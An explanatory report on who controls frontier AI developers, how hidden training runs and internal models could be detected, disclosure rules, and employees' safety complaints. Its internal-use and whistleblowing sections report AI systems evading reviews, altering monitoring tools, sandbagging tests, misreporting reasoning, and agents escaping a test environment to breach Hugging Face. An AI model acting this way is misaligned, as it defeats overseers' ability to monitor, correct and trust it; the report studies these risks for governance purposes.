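Anthropic divides control among its founders, a trust and, on one question, its employees. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That vote elects three of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four.

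No single founder controls Anthropic's special share. If a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Even so, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, like SpaceX. An assessor who sees that label should find out how many people must agree to use the voting majority.

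The trust has four of the board's seven directors, but one of them holds a designated seat that the trust does not fully control. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote (凤凰网, *Anthropic上市在即*, 2026). In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders would each have three secure seats, and the employees could decide what happened to the seventh. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

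A trust that is slow to fill a seat can also lose its majority for as long as the seat stays empty. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty, so its appointees held only three of the six filled seats. According to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing.

It is harder to tell whether the trust could stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. According to the securities filing, however, it can elect and remove directors but generally has no vote on other matters. It also had a right to advance notice of certain major board actions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). To halt a release, the trustees would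 probably have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. An assessor should ask how long that would take, and whether anyone tells the trustees about models still in internal use.

Critics have long doubted the trust's independence. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms that Anthropic had not published. The later forum post found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and its author presumed that any way of dissolving it was in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. Existing trustees choose new ones, so neither the founders nor anyone representing the public appoints them.

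Mowshowitz also argues that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. In October its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are more varied than Theranos's directors were, and one is a scientist, but they would still need independent technical advice to judge whether a model was safe.

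Anthropic's suppliers also have influence through their contracts. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general voting rights. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. The contracts aren't evidence that any supplier has put pressure on Anthropic, but an assessor who looked only at shareholder votes would miss them.

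### OpenAI: when legal power failed

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors failed to overrule their chief executive, Sam Altman, although they appeared to have the power to do so. A nonprofit board controlled the company, investors had no right to choose its members, and Altman owned no shares that could protect him. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

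The employees could credibly threaten to leave. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Many employees had a financial reason to want the company to survive, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter even though he was one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

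The board always had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it reinstated him because its members might otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. An assessor can test any board by asking whether the company could still pay its employees, run its computers and keep its researchers a week after the board dismissed the chief executive.

The dispute is weaker evidence about how staff would respond to a specific danger. The directors gave staff and the public little explanation, so staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't examine. An independent review later found that trust had broken down between Altman and the board. Stokel-Walker notes that people still disagree about exactly what happened. A board that could show its staff a failed safety test might keep more of them on its side.

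The directors had also struggled to learn what the company was doing. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman, later said the board had found out from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove those directors. Delaware's attorney general said a safety committee of the foundation could halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds.

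This is a stronger formal check than any at SpaceX, but it has gaps. Almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. The announced power covers releases, and it is unclear whether the committee could also stop a training run or months of internal use. If the staff and investors sided with the chief executive, the foundation would also face the same practical problem as the board did in 2023.

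### Would a founder use control to slow down?

Founder control is usually defended as a way to protect long-term plans. By that argument, an AI company founder whom nobody can dismiss could delay a dangerous model, lose money for a year and keep the job. A chief executive who could be dismissed might release the model to avoid being replaced.

Epstein credits Musk's concentrated authority with helping SpaceX persist through years of failures and enormous costs until it had reusable rockets. A more conventional company might have given up. But an AI founder with the same control and determination might ignore a warning.

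Evidence on share prices is mixed and bears only indirectly on safety. In the data that Lichtenberg cites, technology companies with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. But Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) describes research in which the valuation premium for companies with unequal voting rights faded and became a discount about seven to nine years after listing. This may be because founders are most useful early on, or because investors gradually learn which founders they should not have trusted.

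Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) claims that protecting social media founders from investors contributed to real-world harm and persistently poor returns. The share-price data only partly support the claim about returns. The claim about harm is more relevant to AI, but comparing AI companies with social media companies in this way would require evidence that investors with more votes would have prevented the harm.

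Investors sometimes favour the long term. In 2021 a small fund called Engine No. 1 thought Exxon was adapting too slowly to climate risk. With the support of three giant index funds, it got three of its candidates elected to the oil company's board, as Davis recounts. Nobody could get directors elected at SpaceX or Meta without the founder's agreement. At OpenAI, however, investors pressed for the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed. Giving every share an equal vote would let shareholders overrule a founder, but it wouldn't ensure that they did so for the sake of safety.

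Anthropic is a useful test because its founders control the general vote and say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz interprets its securities filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. According to Zinner, it has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. It kept about $117 billion from its listing, so it could survive a short pause. A long pause would be very expensive because the company would still owe this money, even though its founders control the vote.

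A charter could let the founder order a pause without anyone's consent but require an independent body's approval, as well as the founder's, to release a frontier model. In the earlier model of judges with random errors, a founder deciding alone approves the harmful project 16% of the time. If an equally accurate and independent body must also agree, that falls to 2.5%, but the beneficial project goes ahead 71% of the time instead of 84%.

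A founder who wants control to be cautious should find that arrangement acceptable, at least for the most dangerous models, because it still protects the founder from impatient shareholders. The argument about market pressure also doesn't justify a clause that makes the founder impossible to dismiss, or rules that keep shareholders' lawsuits out of public view.

### Warning signs

An assessor should look more closely at a developer if any of these apply:

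- The safety committee reports only to the owner, or the owner can replace its members.
- The charter requires the owner's consent to the owner's own removal.
- The owner could sell most of their shares and keep control, or pass control on to relatives.
- Board seats meant for independent directors have stayed empty for months.
- The company publishes its charter but keeps secret an agreement that could override it.
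- Nobody can name a person who could halt a training run against the owner's wishes, or recall an occasion when someone did.
- The owner decides when employees may sell their shares, or whether those who leave can keep them. Staff then have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the owner.

None of these proves that a developer is dangerous, and some have ordinary explanations. For example, a board seat may be empty because a director has just resigned. The sixth is probably the most informative, because it concerns what people in the company have done.

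The example lab's founder might respond to such concerns by writing an independent safety board into the charter and giving it the power to block releases. The assessor should then check who can change the charter. With 81% of the votes, the founder could win even a vote that required a two-thirds majority, and could abolish the safety board the first time it refused a release. The protection would be much stronger if changing the safety board's powers also required its consent and the founder had no say in choosing its members.

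## How to estimate what a developer could keep hidden

A safety board at the example lab could block only the models it knew about, so an assessor needs to estimate how much a developer could hide. A developer could keep an entire frontier project secret, or a well-known company could hide what its best model can do. The second is much easier, because a company can run a secret model on computers that everyone knows it has.

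### The size of a training run

At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one of the example lab's chips would need about 69 million hours to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. All 30,000 working together would need about 2,300 hours, or 96 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would draw about 42 megawatts in total.

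Nvidia's H100 chip is a useful comparison because analysts often measure computing in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks data centres, puts the chip's peak at about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. The example lab therefore gets a fifth of the peak. A more skilled team might double that share and finish in 48 days.

Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s and 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. On similar hardware, the example lab would need about 26 megawatts, or 31 to 38 with cooling and other overheads.

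Renting the chips would cost between $190 million and $245 million. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, which gives the lower figure, and the median advertised price was $3.53, which gives the higher one. Building the 26-megawatt site would cost about $1 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Experiments, failed runs and salaries would add to either cost.

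An assessor should look up the current chip rental price for each estimate. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rental prices and the prices customers pay for AI output moved in opposite directions this year, so falling prices for AI services don't show that training has become cheaper.

A run of 10^26 operations no longer puts a developer in the lead. At the example lab's rate per chip, Colossus 2 could complete one in under three days, and could do 37 times as much computation in 96 days. A large developer could therefore fit an extra run of this size into its ordinary work without any change that outsiders would notice.

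### What outsiders could see

A new, unknown project would leave traces in several places:

- **Chip purchases.** The servers and network for a 26-megawatt site cost over $600 million, so the seller will remember the order, though the buyer may be an intermediary.
- **Power supply.** A utility has to provide tens of megawatts, or the developer has to install its own generators.
- **Buildings.** Cooling units, backup generators and a substation are often visible from above.
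- **Cloud accounts.** A developer that rents chips avoids the first three traces, but its provider knows who is paying and for how many chips.
- **Hiring.** Few people have managed training on this scale, and their former colleagues may notice where they go.

Epoch AI, an outside group, combines such clues to study data centres. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the group searched satellite images of Madison County and recognised buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. Local permits often add details, since diesel generators usually need an air quality permit. Epoch AI can then estimate a site's power by counting the fans on the cooling units. It thinks about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

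The method misses a lot. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It warns that sites under 100 megawatts can go unnoticed, and the example lab's site would be less than half that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Images also can't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates a site's chips, power and cost but marks its main user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one layer of independent verification, because company publications are not enough on their own. The images are a good way to check how much computing power a company has, but they reveal little about its models.

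### Rented chips and cheaper training

A project that rents its computing is easier to hide from satellites than from its supplier. But the supplier may not tell anyone, and Epoch AI notes that arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are often secret. If the servers are sublet, the owner could also be unaware of who is using them. Brokers describe AI developers trying to pass on servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. An official looking for an unknown project would probably learn more from providers' customer records than from satellite photographs.

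Training also becomes cheaper as methods improve. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. The table applies that rate to the example lab's run, keeping its length at 96 days and rental prices at today's level.

| When the run takes place | Operations needed for the same performance | Chips | Power | Rental cost |
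|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 30,000 | 42 MW | $190–245 million |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 MW | $63–82 million |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 | 4.7 MW | $21–27 million |

In two years, then, a project in an unremarkable building could match today's 10^26-operation model with about a ninth of the operations needed to reach California's threshold. The leading developers would benefit from the same methods and have far more chips, so the hidden project would probably still be behind them. But it could still be dangerous if today's model already is.

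### Could one person do it?

One person working alone almost certainly could not build a frontier model from scratch today. One chip would take about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, and $1 million would rent about half a percent of the chip-hours needed. A billionaire could pay for the whole run but would still have to collect the data, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and recognise when training had gone wrong. AI is reducing the number of staff a project needs, but a supplier would still know about the computing.

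One person could more easily start from somebody else's model. Anyone can download published weights and modify them at a small fraction of the original cost, though the best such models are some months behind the leaders. The person could also control, or secretly misuse, the strongest model at an established company, which would require no new data centre.

### The gap between internal and public models

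The public has usually learned how long a company kept a model to itself only after the model was released. Stix and colleagues found two examples besides GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. A delay can be a sign of caution, and OpenAI used an early version of Voice Engine for safety research.

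The gap between internal and released models now appears to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

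Some of the evidence is public and comes from what unreleased models have done. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also caused serious security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

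Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The mathematical results make the general claim credible, but they don't show how far ahead the models are at other tasks. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

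Neither company has one dominant owner, and both have hundreds of staff who might talk to a reporter. If there is no similar report about a smaller, more secretive developer, an assessor shouldn't conclude that it has no such model.

The developer itself may not know what its model can do. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Stix and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. An honest company could then publish results that understate the danger.

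### Two ways internal use could go wrong

Stix and colleagues, whose report comes from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, concentrate on two scenarios. In the first, a company loses control of an AI system that it uses to improve its own AI. Their illustration runs roughly as follows:

1. The company gives the system a broad instruction to improve AI research, and the system cuts the cost of training to a third.
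2. Impressed, the company gives it more computing and lets it manage larger projects.
3. Reviews and human disagreements slow the system down. It quietly works around one of them and gets better results, so training rewards the evasion.
4. The habit persists. The system acquires resources and hides what it is doing, perhaps by changing the tools that monitor it.
5. By the time anyone notices, copies of it are doing essential work throughout the company and are very hard to remove.

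This could happen quickly. If such a system raised the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, a gain that now takes a year would take six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. During the example lab's five months of internal use, its algorithms would become about 2.5 times as efficient, compared with 1.6 times at the ordinary rate. The ninefold gain is an assumption, and a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent it.

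In the second scenario, the system follows instructions and a small group uses it to gain power, as with the executive and the few researchers described earlier. Stix and colleagues emphasize that outsiders might see little of this. Until now, large advances have usually required more chips and electricity. If the gains came from better software, a company could become far more capable without new buildings, and even a perfect satellite survey would not reveal the change.

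The first scenario has more direct evidence. Researchers have caught models scheming, though clumsily, in controlled tests, and Mills's sources describe similar behaviour in newer models. The second scenario needs only an owner with bad intentions and a capable, obedient model, but no one is known to have attempted it.

### Proposed safeguards and other industries

Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for scheming before staff start using it, and to decide in advance which results would lead to restrictions. Each company would set out in a written policy who may use the model and for what. An internal team would run the tests, and a separate board would decide whether to allow internal use. The board would share the results, the usage policy and a description of the model's abilities with cleared staff and selected government agencies. The company and the government would also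 prepare an emergency plan.

If one owner dominates the developer, this board could be as easy to abolish as the example lab's safety board. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees as board members, but in their main version the company appoints those experts. Their alternative, a board of government officials, would be much harder for an owner to replace. Stix and colleagues would give the general public only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race.

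The proposal borrows from American rules on other dangerous products:

- **Biological agents.** A laboratory must register with the government before it possesses certain germs and toxins. It has to submit plans for security, safety and emergencies.
- **New chemicals.** A manufacturer doing research on small quantities must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may be exposed. To try the chemical on a test market, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial is safe, and state the maximum quantity and number of people involved.
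- **New pesticides.** A manufacturer needs a permit from the same agency before testing the product, and must submit the results of any appropriate earlier tests.

These examples are good evidence that the law can regulate a product before anyone sells it. They don't all support strict rules, since a company researching a small quantity of a new chemical doesn't have to notify the agency. Regulators can also list dangerous germs by name and measure a chemical's toxicity, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do until staff have used it for weeks. The limit on test marketing would be a closer equivalent for AI. A developer could tell a regulator how many people will use a new model, for which tasks, and with what permissions, and ask again before expanding any of them.

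### What developers must disclose about internal use

Writing in April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no governance of internal deployment. California and the European Union now have some. The main American rules are in California's SB 53. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, by following a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta declined. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, summarises the most important duties.

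| Rule | What the developer must disclose | To whom | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | The summary, which is exempt from public records requests |
| SB 53, large developers | A safety framework, including how it protects unreleased weights | The public | Trade secrets and security details |
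| SB 53, all frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same office, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases | The incident reports |
| EU code, signatories | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European AI Office | Trade secrets and other sensitive details |
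| EU code, signatories | A safety report on a new model, by the time it goes on the EU market | The European AI Office | The full report; the public may get a summary |

Large developers are those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that plans to sell nothing until it has built a superhuman system could therefore escape the quarterly duty, even though it would use its models only internally. It would still have to report critical incidents once it began training a model above the threshold. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

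If the example lab earns enough to count as large, at least one quarterly summary should be due during its five months of internal use. But the founder's staff write the summary, and the state may have no independent way to check it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.5% of the cost of renting chips for the training run.

The European rules are less clear about internal use. Kodama and Chen list no European equivalent of California's quarterly summary. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Stix and colleagues argue that the Act could still apply, because it also covers systems that a company supplies for its own use. Apollo Research's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* mentions a later memo with the arguments for this reading, possible exceptions and objections.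 Until a regulator or court decides, an assessor shouldn't assume that the European AI Office knows about an unreleased model.

Both sets of rules also cover dangerous models more fully than dangerous owners. They address loss of control, cyberattacks, and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the European code adds harmful manipulation. Neither list includes the risk that a founder uses an obedient model to gain power, so a developer could assess every listed risk honestly without mentioning it.

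### Signs that a disclosure is incomplete

None of these signs proves that a developer is hiding something, and each has an innocent explanation:

- The company has far more computing than its announced models and customers seem to need. It may be running many small experiments, repeating failed runs or renting chips to others.
- Staff announce results that no released model can reproduce. They may have used a specialised system, or spent more computing on each question than any customer would pay for.
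- The published tests cover a different version from the one staff use. Developers update models often, and the difference may be trivial.
- Spending continues for months without a release. A training run may have failed, or the company may be holding the model back to make it safer.
- The quarterly summaries barely change after staff start using a new model. The new model may be no riskier, or its assessment may be unfinished.
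- The company answers questions only about "deployed" models. Its lawyers may be following a legal definition, so the assessor should ask the same questions about every model in use.

The first sign is the easiest to check with numbers. In a year, the example lab's 30,000 chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI says data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At 70%, the lab would have about 2.65 × 10^26 operations available. If it has announced one model that took 10^26, the remaining 1.65 × 10^26 would be enough to serve its customers and run experiments, or to train a second frontier model that it hasn't disclosed. The assessor should ask the lab to account for this computing by model and purpose, and have a vetted outsider compare the answer with the logs of what the chips ran.

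## What happened when AI employees raised concerns

An outsider needs a reason to ask to inspect the example lab's computing logs, and that reason will often come from an employee. An employee who notices a danger would normally tell a manager first. If nothing happened, they might try a safety team, the board, an authority, an outside expert or the press. Employees of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have tried different options from this list since 2024. Many of the facts are disputed, and the documents that could settle them are mostly confidential.

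### Managers and safety teams

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company in a California court in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for pressing for safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, defied those directives and rejected the safeguards. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders.

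These are only allegations, and xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Kim has an interest in the outcome because he is seeking damages and now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on AI risks.

If he is right about Musk, the case is not simply one of a reckless owner and a cautious employee. Musk had the power to overrule Ba at any time, but he first had to learn that Ba was ignoring him. Even an owner with complete control hears about most problems from subordinates, but the owner also chooses those subordinates and can ask to see the test results.

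Suppose engineers' warnings about dangers at the example lab go through a manager, then the head of safety, then the founder's deputy, and each passes on 70% of the warnings they receive. The founder then receives 34% of the warnings. If half the engineers whose warnings don't reach the founder go to an outside inspector, 67% of the warnings reach either the founder or the inspector.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter in which 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives cite The New York Times. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the letter.

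Months after that warning, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The two employees may not have foreseen the break-in, but better monitoring might have caught it. OpenAI later said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This only partly supports the employees, because it is easier to design a monitor that catches a breach once you know how it happened.

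In another OpenAI case, the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, point out that retaliation is hard to prove in such a case. It is equally hard for an outsider to rule out OpenAI's explanation.

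A company can also close the team that employees would have taken their concerns to. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, created two years earlier to keep its work on AGI in line with its founding purpose. The team's leader said its research was "wrapping up". The closure left OpenAI with one fewer group whose job was to raise such concerns, though it is not evidence of retaliation, since companies reorganise often.

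### The board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, said he gave some board members a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He also said the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said his concerns, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure.

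Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued against secret training after leaving OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company had removed three directors focused on AGI safety after the attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

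### The 2024 exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also prohibited them from revealing that it existed. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and her co-authors, and he refused to sign.

After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that company documents with his signature gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it and said it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

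Altman's statement that OpenAI had never used the clause is weak evidence that the clause had no effect. A departing employee with $2 million of equity who saw a 20% chance of losing it would expect to lose $400,000 on average by refusing to sign. Most people would sign, so the company might never need to enforce the clause.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that laws protecting people who report crimes were little help when the risk was not yet illegal. They asked companies to:

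- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks;
- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and that its staff could already use an anonymous hotline. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, so they evidently did not feel safe using their names.

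Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter's signatories described the company as reckless without giving many details. They may have had little to report, but the confidentiality agreements they complained about would also have prevented them from saying more, so readers could not tell which explanation was true.

### Outside experts

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Free Press Journal, summarising a report in The Wall Street Journal, says a related investigation began after a September news article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The article described a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and all three had worked to keep that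 possible.

OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which messages were set to disappear.

The three describe their situations differently in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

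- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation.
- Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with directors and top executives.
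- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

They deny being the source of the article, which they say damaged their work. Korbak said on social media that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details.

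OpenAI first said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). When the researchers published their letter a week later, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments.

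Several days after the dismissals, it was still unclear what information the researchers had allegedly shared, or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company had good reason to worry about leaks, because weeks earlier, according to Free Press Journal, the authorities had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who was accused of bugging a room where executives met.

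The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. People use them for privacy as well as concealment, and any messages that vanished might have cleared the researchers or incriminated them. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, but Balesni acknowledges sharing edited materials. OpenAI may consider those materials confidential even if he does not. Without learning something about a model's design, an outside expert can hardly judge whether its reasoning is becoming harder to read.

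In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI for a written rule on what staff could tell outside evaluators, so that nobody would have to guess. It is unclear whether OpenAI had one before the dismissals. The researchers also feared that the company would use their dismissal to limit evaluators' access. In September Altman had promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI might have imposed these restrictions even without the dismissals.

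By Balesni's account, the board had been a weak safeguard. Some directors knew about his work with other companies, and he understood that senior people supported it, but he still lost his job. The letter went to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. The company replied the next day in a post from its newsroom account.

### Public authorities

None of these employees is known to have reported a specific danger to a regulator before going public. Officials mostly got involved after an incident or a news report, when it was too late to prevent the harm.

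Congress first asked about the security incidents. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and dozens of other members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies replied. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar called both replies insufficient and said neither company had released the computer logs the letter requested. Anthropic also did not address a question about how often, in the past year, its internally deployed models had acted outside the environments meant to contain them.

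Twenty House Democrats signed Casar's October letter about the dismissals. They asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees who warned about monitoring.

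OpenAI had until 13 November to reply, and it is unclear whether it did. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer a letter, and the signatories were then in the House minority, so they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own.

State and federal agencies have more power. Nolan reports that California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency can demand records of a warning that executives rejected, but only if it knows the warning exists. Employees may hesitate to tell the agency, because their legal protection depends heavily on what they report and to whom.

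### The public

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on social media that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with him under their own names, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). They presumably did not expect to lose their jobs for it. The four OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter were more cautious and did so anonymously.

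Anthropic could hardly have called the general warning absurd, since it mentioned existential risks to humanity in its stock-market filing soon afterwards. Coxon also criticised the decisions of Anthropic and OpenAI, accusing them of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic did not concede this in the filing.

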